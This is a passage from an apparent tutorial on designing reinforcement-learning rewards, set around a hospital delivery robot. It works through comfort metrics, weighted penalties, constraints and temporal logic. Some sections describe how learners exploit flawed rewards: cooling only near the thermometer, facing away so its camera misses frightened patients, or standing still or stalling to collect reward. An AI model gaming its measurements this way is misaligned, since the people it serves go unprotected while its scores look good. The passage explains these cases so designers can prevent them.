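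That looks like a ready-made reward for a heating system. Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, compared the formula with votes from real buildings in the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, a collection of field studies named after the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Nearly 57,000 records contained both a vote and a prediction:

| Test | Result |
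|---|---|
| Prediction fell in the same category as the vote | 34% of cases |
| Same, when the prediction was "neutral" | 43% |
| Same, when the prediction was "cold" | 7% |
| Average error | About one point on the seven-point scale |
| Variation in votes that the prediction explained | 8% |

Always guessing "neutral" would have been right about 41% of the time, because that is the share of people who voted neutral. Both this guess and a model that Cheung and colleagues built from air temperature alone were more accurate than PMV on this database.

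Fanger's formula predicts a group's average vote, and even a perfect prediction of the average would miss many individual votes, so Cheung and colleagues also tested the formula against averages. When the prediction rose by one point, the mean vote rose by only 0.41, so a room with a predicted vote of +2 ("warm") got an average vote of about +1. *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models* later compared two versions of the formula and found that both were right about a third of the time. It used the same database, so it isn't independent confirmation.

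The PMV formula exaggerates how cold or hot people feel, so a controller that is penalized whenever PMV moves away from zero will use energy heating or cooling people who are already comfortable. Keeping PMV at zero doesn't guarantee comfort either. When PMV was "neutral", about a quarter of occupants found conditions unacceptable, compared with the roughly 5% the formula predicts.

The two inputs about people, clothing and activity, are another weak point because a thermostat can't measure them. Rupp, Kazanci and Toftum (2021), in *Investigating current trends in clothing insulation*, call clothing one of the hardest inputs to estimate in field studies. If the designer enters a fixed value, the controller learns to make the room comfortable for someone in standard clothes, whatever people are actually wearing. In a hospital ward, a patient under a blanket and a nurse who has been on her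 feet for hours should get different predictions at the same moment. Sensor placement creates another loophole. If the only thermometer hangs near an air vent, the controller can earn its reward by cooling the air around the thermometer while the far end of the ward stays too warm.

### Ride comfort: measuring motion

ISO 2631 is the corresponding standard for people in moving vehicles. It takes accelerations, which a cheap sensor can measure, weights them by frequency and direction, and produces a rating of how uncomfortable the vibration or shock is likely to be. The standard warns that the same vibration may be unacceptable in one situation and exhilarating in another.

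*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* compared its models with people's ratings of short pulses of motion. The vibration model fitted the ratings poorly, while the shock model, which puts more emphasis on acceleration, fitted them reasonably well. Discomfort increased with acceleration, by an amount that depended on the direction of the acceleration. The findings on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, are harder to interpret, because participants found short pulses with high jerk more comfortable, but one set of ratings showed discomfort falling as the pulses became longer. A designer who penalises jerk therefore can't be sure that people will prefer the resulting ride.

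Designers often use something cruder than either model. One driving reward that Knox and colleagues reproduce has a smoothness penalty of 0.1 for every tenth of a second in which the car speeds up or slows down, however hard it does so. A car that can choose how hard to brake would lose 1 point for a one-second emergency stop and 4 for a gentle four-second stop, so it would learn to brake abruptly.

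Averages have the opposite weakness, because they hide single events. Braking at 3 m/s² for one second in an otherwise perfectly smooth ten-minute ride gives a root-mean-square acceleration of only 0.12 m/s². An accelerometer also wouldn't register a passenger's fear when the driver brakes late, because the fear is worst before the car slows down.

### From the simulator to the corridor

A simulator already computes the positions and forces needed for these measures, but on a real robot someone has to install a sensor for each quantity or estimate it from other readings.

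The pain experiments show how much equipment it can take to measure even a single blow. Han and colleagues recorded force 10,000 times a second, and on average it peaked between 28 and 41 milliseconds after contact. A controller that read its sensors 100 times a second would get only three or four readings before the peak. If the delivery robot checked its force sensor only once in each one-second step, it could easily miss the collision, so the sensor has to store the highest value between checks. Han and colleagues also stuck a pressure-sensing film to the striker, but they discarded its data because the film didn't cover the whole contact area and was probably too slow to capture the peaks. Behrens and colleagues used data from such a film but had to fill its blind spots with estimates.

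The sensor's position also affects its reading, so Behrens and colleagues corrected their force measurements for the mass in front of the sensor. By the same calculation, a delivery robot with a 10 kg front shell and 40 kg behind the sensor would register only 80% of the true contact force before correction. Zanella and colleagues warn that estimates of an arm's effective mass can also be wrong, because they depend on a model that changing loads, flexible parts and friction can make inaccurate.

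Another option is to put sensors in the machine's surroundings, as the drone-racing laboratories did with motion capture. If the equipment is used only to calculate the reward, engineers can remove it after training, because a trained policy doesn't need a reward to act. But after that nobody is measuring the outcome, so nobody will notice if the policy starts to drift.

For the delivery robot, the finished record might look like this:

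| Outcome | Whose interests | Measurement | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples arrive on time | Laboratory, patients awaiting results | Scan at the laboratory door | Samples shaken or spoilt on the way |
| Nobody gets hurt | Patients, visitors, staff | Peak force on the front shell | Contact at the sides; how frail the person is |
| Nobody is frightened | Patients, visitors | Speed and distance when passing people | People who hear the robot but can't see it |
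| The corridor stays clear | Nurses, porters | Seconds spent standing near a door or bed | Whether anybody needed to get through |
| Low running costs | Hospital management | Electricity used | Wear in the wheels and motors |

Speed and distance are only proxies for fright, so the hospital would have to ask some patients how frightened they were and compare their answers with the measurements. The choice of instrument also matters. If the robot detects people with its own camera, it receives no penalty for frightening a patient the camera misses, and training could reward a habit of facing away from the beds as it passes. A camera on the corridor wall would record the patient whichever way the robot was facing.

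## Combining the outcomes into one number

The hospital's record now contains scans at a door, force on a shell in newtons, distance from a patient in metres, time beside a bed in seconds, and electricity use. These measurements have different units, so the designer can't add them directly, but the learner maximises a single return. The designer usually combines them in a weighted sum, multiplying each measurement by a number, called its weight, and adding the results.

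### Weights as exchange rates

The delivery robot's original reward is a weighted sum of three outcomes:

return = 10 × deliveries − 0.01 × seconds − 50 × contacts

The ratio of two weights sets how much one outcome counts relative to the other. One contact cancels the reward from five deliveries, and is penalized as much as 5,000 seconds (83 minutes) of delay. No instrument can measure what these ratios should be. Whoever typed the 50 made a judgement about patients and time, perhaps without noticing.

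*Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) describes a reward that adds up weighted penalties for collision risk, for straying from a desired speed, and for unnecessary lane changes and acceleration. The weight on the speed penalty determines how aggressively the car drives.

Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying the whole reward by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as Knox points out in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. But adding a constant to each step's reward can change the best behaviour if runs differ in length. If the designer added 0.02 to each second's reward, the delivery robot would gain 0.01 for every second it stayed out, and its best plan would be to deliver just before the 600-second limit.

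### How large should the penalty be?

Suppose slow driving never touches anyone, and fast driving touches someone on a fraction p of trips. The expected returns are:

fast = 10 − 0.6 − 50p

slow = 10 − 1.2 = 8.8

Fast driving scores higher whenever p is below 0.012, or about one contact in 83 trips. At 100 trips a day, that allows more than one contact a day. If the hospital will tolerate only one contact in 100,000 trips, the penalty has to be 0.6 / 0.00001, or 60,000.

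That penalty creates a new problem early in training. A beginner that touches someone on 1% of its slow trips averages 8.8 − 600, or about −591. Standing still until the time limit costs only 6, so the robot learns to stand still. This table shows the contact rates at which the best choice changes:

| Penalty for a contact | Fast beats perfectly safe slow driving if contacts are rarer than | Slow driving beats standing still if contacts are rarer than |
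|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 83 trips | 1 in 3.4 trips |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,667 trips | 1 in 68 trips |
| 60,000 | 1 in 100,000 trips | 1 in 4,054 trips |

Knox and colleagues suggest two ways around this objection to high penalties. The designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin training with a low penalty and raise it as the policy improves. A robot that touches someone on 1% of trips will still drive at any penalty below 1,480, and once it touches someone on only 0.1% of trips, the penalty can rise to 14,800. Knox and colleagues insist that the low penalty is only a training aid. The true reward should include the full penalty from the start, because the harm of a collision does not depend on how well the car has learned to drive.

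Rare contacts are also hard to learn from. If a robot touches someone once in 100,000 trips, it has a 74% chance of touching nobody in 30,000 training trips, so the learner usually can't distinguish its policy from a perfect one. Some algorithms also clip rewards, which means they limit every reward to a fixed range such as −1 to 1. Knox warns about this with the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. Clipping reduces the delivery robot's penalty for contact from 60,000 to 1 and its reward for a delivery from 10 to 1, but leaves the time penalty unchanged. Fast driving then scores higher than safe slow driving, even if the fast robot touches someone on more than half its trips.

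### Finding the indifference point

Knox and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a test for any reward function. The designer picks a bad outcome, a safe default and a good outcome. For a car, these are crashing halfway to the destination, staying parked and arriving. If the returns are in the right order, there is some probability p of arriving at which setting off has the same expected return as staying parked:

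G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return, and this value of p is the indifference point. For the delivery robot with its original penalty of 50, the returns are −40.6 for a fast trip with a contact, −6 for standing still and 9.4 for a fast trip without a contact, so p = 0.692. The robot gets a higher average return by setting off than by standing still, even if it touches someone on 30% of its trips, or about once every 200 m.

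Ranking the outcomes correctly is therefore not enough. In his slides, Knox assigns −50 to a crash, 0 to staying parked and 10 to arriving, which is the order anyone would choose. But with these values, a trip with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected reward of 9 − 5 = 4, which is higher than staying parked, even though few people would accept that risk.

#### Nine published driving rewards

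Knox and colleagues applied the test to nine rewards from research papers published between 2017 and 2020. They estimated these returns, without discounting:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
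| City driving, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| City driving along a set path, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Motorway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(The paper prints −515.71 for the first crash, but its formula gives about −2,342, which is also the value that fits its final result.)

In seven of the nine rewards, crashing halfway earns more than staying parked. In the 2018 city reward, for example, the car earns one point for each km/h of speed every tenth of a second. It loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, but earns more than that in 0.2 seconds of driving at 60 km/h. Arriving still earns the most in all nine, so a car that could always arrive safely would do so. The order of crashing and staying parked matters when the car can't be sure of arriving safely, for example in thick fog.

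The remaining two reward functions rank the outcomes correctly but set a very low standard of safety. At the intersection, p is 0.835, or about five successful turns for every crash. Each turn is about 20 m long, so under this reward function driving is worthwhile even for a car that crashes every 0.11 km. For the car among pedestrians, the figure is 1.02 km.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with human crash rates from the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), in which American drivers aged 16 and 17 had the highest rate per mile. They multiplied that rate by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of the same age. They reasoned that society's indifference point lies between these two rates, since the law lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving. Even the strictest of the nine rewards makes driving worthwhile for a car that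 crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager.

The comparison is rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds, the figures for human drivers include only crashes that the police recorded, and nobody should hold a racing game to the standards of a real road. But these problems are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

A larger crash penalty would correct the order in the table. For the roundabout, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to more than 661 before staying parked scored higher than crashing. To match the drunk teenager, it would have to be roughly 20 million, and a penalty that large brings back the problem of the robot that learns to stand still.

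Knox advises starting with a simple weighted sum and adjusting the weights until the reward ranks gambles as the designer would. This is easier than choosing weights directly, because people are much more likely to have an opinion about how often a robot may bump into someone than about whether a bump is worth 50 points.

### Money as the common unit

Another way to choose weights is to express every outcome in money. Knox and colleagues propose a driving reward equal to the expected change in net profit, added up over everyone the drive affects. Fuel and repairs already have prices. For other outcomes, the designer could estimate what people would pay to gain or avoid them.

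Governments put a dollar value even on preventing deaths. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. This is a way of pricing small risks across many people. At that value, reducing one person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $116.

Suppose a minute's delay costs the hospital 50 cents, and the delivery robot saves one minute per trip by driving fast. If the hospital accepts one contact in 100,000 trips in return, it is valuing a contact at $50,000. A manager can compare $50,000 with the cost of treating a bruised hip or settling a claim much more easily than 60,000 points.

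Expressing outcomes in money makes the exchange rates between them visible, but it doesn't determine what those rates should be. A patient's fear has no market price, and how much people would pay depends partly on how much they have. Adding up profit over everyone also means that a gain to the hospital can outweigh an injury to a patient who gets none of it. When Knox and colleagues proposed such a reward, they knew of no driving system that had been trained with one.

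### Can one number ever be enough?

The right weights are hard to find, and for some goals they may not exist. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the opposite. His reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number.

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough*, arguing that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough* (a scalar is a single number). They accepted that agents might maximise reward but argued for several separate rewards, partly because they thought a single one carried unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour in a very capable AI. A designer of delivery robots can ignore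 the dispute about intelligence but needs to know which goals a single number can express.

#### A task with no reward

The standard kind of reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current step, meaning where the machine is, what it does and where that takes it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable reward of this kind.

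One of their examples is the task "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do. A hospital might want something similar. Suppose the robot should keep to one side of the corridor so that people know where to expect it, and the hospital doesn't mind which side. The corridor has two stretches. The robot knows which stretch it is in, but in the second it has no record of the side it chose in the first. If a is the reward for the first stretch and b the reward for the second, the four possible trips earn:

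| Trip | Return |
|---|---|
| Left, then left | a(left) + b(left) |
| Right, then right | a(right) + b(right) |
| Left, then right | a(left) + b(right) |
| Right, then left | a(right) + b(left) |

The first two returns have the same sum as the last two because they contain the same four rewards. So the designer can't choose rewards that give both consistent trips higher returns than both inconsistent ones.

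The remedy is to let the robot remember which side it took, so that the reward can penalise switching sides. However, adding this memory gives the robot more situations to learn about.

Abel and colleagues also tested randomly generated tasks in very small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. They wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it requires a complete model of a finite environment, which no hospital has. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A reward that works in one hospital's corridors may therefore need to be changed for another's.

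#### What a goal must look like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories of what the machine observes and does, including gambles between histories. A Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can express those preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions. The hospital examples here are illustrations:

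| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good | Managers cannot say whether a late sample is worse than a frightened patient |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | A committee votes for quick over gentle, gentle over cheap, and cheap over quick |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, keeps their order | A limit on the average number of contacts |
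| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | No saving of time justifies any risk of a broken hip |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Keep to one side, whichever it is |

The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They guarantee that a reward function exists, but the reward may depend on the machine's entire history. The fifth makes it possible to calculate the reward from the latest step alone. Continuity also makes the indifference-point test work, because without it there may be no p to find.

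An ordinary safety rule can violate independence. Suppose the hospital wants its robot to deliver as quickly as possible while touching someone on no more than 1% of trips on average. The robot touches someone on 2% of trips when it drives fast and never when it drives slowly, so the hospital prefers slow driving because fast driving breaks the rule. But if the robot drives fast on half its trips, its contact rate is exactly 1%, which the rule allows, and it delivers sooner than if it always drove slowly. The hospital therefore prefers this mixture to either speed alone. No single reward can reproduce these preferences, because the expected return of a mixture always lies between the expected returns of its parts. This is one reason to state a limit as a separate constraint.

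Goals that involve risk can also cause trouble. If the laboratory cares mainly that every delivery takes the same time, the robot should hurry after a delay at the lift and go slowly otherwise. Its best speed depends on what happened earlier, so a reward based only on the present step can't produce this behaviour. As with the two sides of the corridor, extra information solves the problem, and a clock that starts with each trip would be enough here.

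The gaps in completeness are harder to fix, because no sensor can supply a preference that people don't have. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concludes that a reward can encode only goals whose outcomes people can compare and put on a common scale. If the managers haven't decided how two outcomes compare, a designer who assigns weights to them anyway is making up the answer.

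These results show limits on what a reward can express, but they don't explain why the driving rewards were poor. All nine could have ranked the three outcomes correctly and reflected a realistic tolerance for crashes if their designers had made the collision penalty large enough.

### Keeping the outcomes separate

Multi-objective reinforcement learning puts off the choice of weights. The algorithm keeps a separate total for each outcome and learns several policies, each suited to a different balance between them. For the delivery robot, it might produce these three:

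| Policy | Seconds per trip | Contacts per 100,000 trips | Best if the penalty for a contact is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60 | 900 | Below about 23 |
| Medium | 80 | 40 | Between about 23 and 1,000 |
| Slow | 120 | 0 | Above 1,000 |

The hospital can look at the consequences before it chooses a penalty. It can also see that the exact penalty often doesn't matter, since penalties of 50 and 900 lead to the same policy. And if priorities change, it can switch policies without training again. Knox and colleagues give the example of fuel, whose price changes often enough that a car's owner might want to adjust the weight given to fuel use from week to week. For weighted sums, they recommend methods that learn to predict each outcome separately, so that people can apply new weights to old predictions.

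Separate totals also make it possible to choose a compromise that no weighted sum would select. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for gentleness, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. With equal weights of 0.5, the extremes get 5 and the compromise gets 4. Any other weights that sum to 1 raise one of the extremes above 5 and leave the compromise at 4, so it never wins. Alternating between the extremes would average 5 on both, but half the patients would be handled roughly, so a hospital that cares about each patient may prefer the policy that always scores 4. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof that several rewards together can express tasks that a single one can't, and add that any such task must violate at least one of their five conditions.

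Somebody still has to choose a policy from the table, and that choice implies a range of exchange rates between outcomes. Knox and colleagues note that most of their checks apply to this choice as they do to weights chosen in advance. The options become harder to survey as outcomes are added. With eight outcomes and five possible weights for each, there are 390,625 combinations. The method can also separate only the outcomes that the designer has measured, which in the table above do not include fright.

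## Using limits and logical rules instead of weights

A hospital manager who can't say how many points a robot should lose for touching someone may find it easy to say that this should happen on at most one trip in 100,000. Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy under limits like this. The manager may also want the robot to stay half a metre from people and reach the laboratory door. Temporal logic can express both requirements, the first as a rule that must always hold and the second as something that must eventually happen.

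### Constraints, and the weight that training finds

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers should state such limits directly, using a framework called the constrained Markov decision process. The learner still maximises an expected return, but the designer also defines one or more costs, such as the number of contacts, and sets a limit on each:

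maximise J(π), subject to C₁(π) ≤ d₁, C₂(π) ≤ d₂, …

Here π is the policy, J its expected return, each C the expected total of one cost over a run, and each d the limit on that cost. A policy that exceeds any limit doesn't count as a solution, however high its return.

Standard learning algorithms need a single number, so a common method folds the limits back into one expression, the Lagrangian:

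L = J(π) − λ₁(C₁(π) − d₁) − λ₂(C₂(π) − d₂) − …

Each multiplier, λ (lambda), works like the weight on a penalty, but the algorithm adjusts it during training. The algorithm raises λ if a batch of runs exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the batch stays below the limit.

Take the earlier limit of contacts on 1% of trips, for a robot that touches someone on 2% of its fast trips and on none of its slow ones. The table shows the Lagrangian for different values of λ, which replaces the fixed penalty:

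| λ | Fast | Slow | What the learner prefers | What happens to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.40 | 8.80 | Fast | Rises |
| 20 | 9.20 | 9.00 | Fast | Rises |
| 30 | 9.10 | 9.10 | Either | Settles near here |
| 40 | 9.00 | 9.20 | Slow | Falls |

Training set the penalty for a contact at about 30 points, so nobody at the hospital had to choose the number. With that penalty, the best policy within the limit is to drive fast on a random half of trips.

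The limit holds only on average. On a fast trip, the robot's chance of touching someone is still twice the hospital's figure. A hospital that wants the same protection on every trip has to limit something the robot controls each time, such as its speed near people.

### Specifying behaviour by how often it happens

Most research on constraints is about keeping a machine safe while it learns. Roy and colleagues asked whether constraints also make behaviour easier to specify. Their simulated game character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time.

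They first tried ordinary penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one policy for every combination:

| Requirements | Policies trained | Policies that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

A finer search might have found a combination that worked, and an experienced engineer wouldn't search blindly. But the 343 attempts already took more than a billion simulated steps.

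For the constrained version, the team gave each requirement a cost of 1 at every step where the unwanted behaviour occurred and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of time spent on that behaviour, so the designer can write the limit as a percentage. With other kinds of cost, the designer may need a trial run to find a sensible range for the limit.

Training succeeded with each of five constraints on its own. With all five at once, the character respected the limits but never learned to reach the goal, like a delivery robot that avoids contacts by standing still. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a constraint that required the character to reach the goal in 99% of runs. Training went faster when the multiplier for that constraint could also increase the weight on the main reward, which was given for progress towards the goal.

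When the team set an impossible constraint, that the character never touch the ground, the multiplier kept growing until learning collapsed. Scaling all the weights to add up to 1 prevented this. With these changes, the method also worked on a larger map with four constraints, though training took up to 50 million steps.

The comparison with hand-set weights isn't exact, because the runs with five constraints lasted 10 million steps, while each policy in the weight search trained for only 3 million. A bigger problem for robots, which can hurt people during training, is that the character broke its limits while learning.

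### The cost of proving that a limit holds

Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that contacts are rarer than one in 100,000 trips. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of n trips in a row without a contact would be 0.99999ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 300,000. At two minutes a trip, the test takes about 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months of continuous driving. If the robot touches somebody once during the test, the hospital needs about 474,000 trips in total, with no second contact.

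Ten robots running the same policy could finish the 300,000 trips in six weeks. This assumes that the policy and the conditions stay the same, so a software update restarts the count. A simulator can run the trips much faster, but the result then applies to simulated patients.

Rare contacts also make the multiplier swing. If a robot touches someone once in 10,000 trips, which is ten times the limit, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 trips will have no contact. The multiplier falls slightly after each of these batches, then rises 99 times as much after a batch with one contact.

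A limit on a more common event takes less time to test. The hospital could require that fewer than one trip in 1,000 include a pass within half a metre of someone at more than 0.36 m/s. About 3,000 trips (100 hours) without such a pass would give the same 95% confidence. But the hospital would then be assuming that fewer fast, close passes mean fewer contacts.

### Rules about order and time

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how things change over time. Computer scientists first used it to check whether systems behaved as specified. Its best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

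| Operator | Meaning | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Next | True at the next step | After the alarm, the robot is stationary at the next step |
| Always | True at every step | The robot never blocks the fire door |
| Eventually | True at some step | The sample reaches the laboratory |
| Until | One thing stays true until another becomes true | The lid stays shut until the robot arrives |

Logical rules are attractive because a short formula can replace a lot of work on rewards. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a project summary from Penn ASSET at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a cooking robot that should always avoid spilling and eventually cook pasta.

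Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to measurements. If d is the distance to the nearest person in metres and e the distance to the door, the hospital's rule is:

always (d ≥ 0.5) and eventually (e ≤ 0.2)

The 0.2 is a tolerance, because no robot stops at exactly the right point.

STL can also measure by how much a run satisfies a rule. This measure is the robustness. For a single comparison, it is the margin to the threshold. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the run, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. For a run with three measurements:

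| Measurement | Distance to people | Margin (d − 0.5) | Distance to door | Margin (0.2 − e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 m | 0.4 | 40 m | −39.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 m | 0.1 | 20 m | −19.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 m | 0.2 | 0 m | 0.2 |

The part about people scores 0.1 and the part about the door scores 0.2, so the whole rule scores 0.1. A positive score means the run satisfied the rule. Zhao and Campos (2021) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* that a disturbance smaller than the score can't turn success into failure. Here, the robot could have passed 9 cm closer and still kept the rule.

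The score has several weaknesses as a reward. It covers a whole run, so the learner gets it only at the end. It can also let a larger fault mask a smaller one. If the robot stops 3 m from the door, the run scores −2.8 whether the robot stayed 0.6 m from people or came within 0.1 m of them. Taking the smaller part also treats being 10 cm too close to a patient as equal to stopping 10 cm too far from the door. If one part of the rule used newtons, the designer would have to rescale it, and the choice of scale would work much like a weight.

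Zhao and Campos designed a simpler language in which users combine commands such as "reach", "avoid" and "minimize" with a target range. Their software tracks which part of the task comes next and gives a reward at every step. The user no longer writes a reward formula but still has to supply the range.

#### Reward machines

Reward machines also track progress through a task. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a reward machine as a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving between them and a reward function for each state. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with only one state.

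A reward machine with three states (no side chosen, left and right) can supply the memory that the robot needs to keep to one side of the corridor. The machine switches to "left" or "right" on the first stretch, and after that it subtracts points whenever the robot is on the other side. The policy also has to take the machine's state as input.

### Ranking requirements instead of weighting them

*HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that turns ranked requirements into a reward. The designer sorts the requirements into three classes: safety, which must always hold; a single target, which the machine must reach; and comfort, which it should respect as often as possible without endangering the other two. In one example, a car on a track has seven requirements. Not hitting a wall is the safety requirement, finishing a lap is the target, and the other five, such as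 smooth steering, are comfort requirements.

Every requirement gets a score between 0 and 1. Safety scores are all or nothing, while the others can take any value in between. With one requirement of each kind, the method combines the scores as

Ψ = safety + safety × target + safety × target × comfort

Suppose the delivery robot is halfway to the door (0.5), is keeping its distance (1), and scores 0.8 for comfort. Then Ψ = 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. At the door, with the same comfort score, Ψ would be 2.8. If the robot comes too close to someone, Ψ drops to 0, because every term contains the safety score. At each step the robot receives the change in Ψ, plus 1 for reaching the target.

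Berducci and colleagues apply potential-based shaping and prove that adding these changes to the reward for the target does not alter which policy is best. In theory, then, comfort only guides the learning. However, the proof assumes no discounting, and the paper lists a discount factor of 0.99 for four tasks. With that factor, each step in effect adds about 1% of Ψ to the reward, which may help explain why comfort improved in the experiments.

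The team trained ten policies per method on each of eight simulated tasks and tested every policy 50 times. They compared *HPRS* with the reward supplied with each task, with weighted sums and with rewards based on temporal logic. The table gives the share of test runs that met the safety requirements and reached the target:

| Task | HPRS | Supplied reward | Equal weights | Safety weighted most | Robustness of one formula |
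|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, with obstacle | 87% | 78% | 90% | 78% | 0% |
| Lunar lander, with obstacle | 91% | 72% | 91% | 91% | 0% |
| Two-legged walker | 96% | 99% | 40% | 43% | 45% |
| Same walker, rough ground | 85% | 29% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Car on a track | 73% | 74% | 69% | 75% | 32% |
| Car following another | 99% | 97% | 73% | 81% | 12% |
| Four-legged robot | 90% | 96% | 73% | 7% | 0% |
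| Humanoid | 74% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

HPRS was the most consistent method, although the humanoid did much better with its supplied reward. The weighted sums did well on simple tasks but badly on most walking tasks, though the team tried only two sets of weights. The poor results in the last column fit the problem of one fault hiding another.

Ranking safety first didn't guarantee it. On rough ground, the HPRS walker broke its safety requirement in 15% of runs.

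Comfort requirements can also conflict with each other. With all of them included, the car on the track stayed below its maximum speed 99% of the time, up from 36% without them, and its controls were smooth 70% of the time, up from 32%. But it stayed above its minimum speed only 48% of the time, down from 89%.

Berducci and colleagues also ran trained policies on one-tenth-scale model cars, which completed a lap and followed another car. They report these runs as demonstrations, without success rates. They tested at most seven requirements per task and call handling larger numbers of conflicting requirements an open challenge. They say a self-driving car may have to consider more than 200 rules.

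### What a learner can guarantee

For discounted rewards, some algorithms will, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy within a number of steps that researchers can calculate in advance. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a rule written in linear temporal logic (LTL) allows such a guarantee in every environment only if a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Eventually reach the door" doesn't meet this condition, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet may still arrive later. Nor does "Always keep your distance", since a run that has been safe so far may still go wrong.

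Their proof uses pairs of environments that look the same until something rare happens. Imagine a door with two unmarked buttons. Each press has a small chance p of doing anything at all, in which case one button opens the door and the other locks it for good. A robot that knows the right button will eventually get through, but a robot that has never seen either button work can only guess. If it may fail to learn a good policy with probability at most δ, the number of practice presses N must satisfy

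N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 5%, that is about 230,000 presses if p is 1 in 100,000, and 2.3 million if p is 1 in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no fixed number is enough. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on a problem like this, the algorithms needed far more practice as p fell.

A deadline solves the problem in theory. If the door must open within 600 presses and p is 1 in 100,000, even the best robot succeeds in only 0.6% of runs, so choosing the wrong button lowers the success rate by at most 0.6 percentage points. The delivery robot's 600-second limit has the same effect. Knowing the smallest chance that matters would also help, though hospitals rarely know it.

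Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm can give this kind of guarantee for all "always" or all "eventually" rules. They also note that many existing methods work well in experiments. Robots may therefore still learn from logical rules, but nobody can promise in advance how much practice will be enough. Researchers are still looking for narrower guarantees, for example in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) and *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026).

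### Can people write and check the rules?

Supporters of logical rules often assume that people find them easier than rewards. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested a related assumption with people who weren't AI experts. Participants watched a video of a robot or car doing a simple task, then tried to describe the task to a computer both as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by assigning points to combinations of facts and actions.

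| Version of the study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, three tasks | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also showed when facts stopped being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| One task, points for facts only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The most common mistake with goals was to include a condition that was true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. No final state can satisfy a list of goals that includes such a condition. The same description could be correct in temporal logic, since the robot did "eventually" hold the suitcase, but the study didn't test temporal logic.

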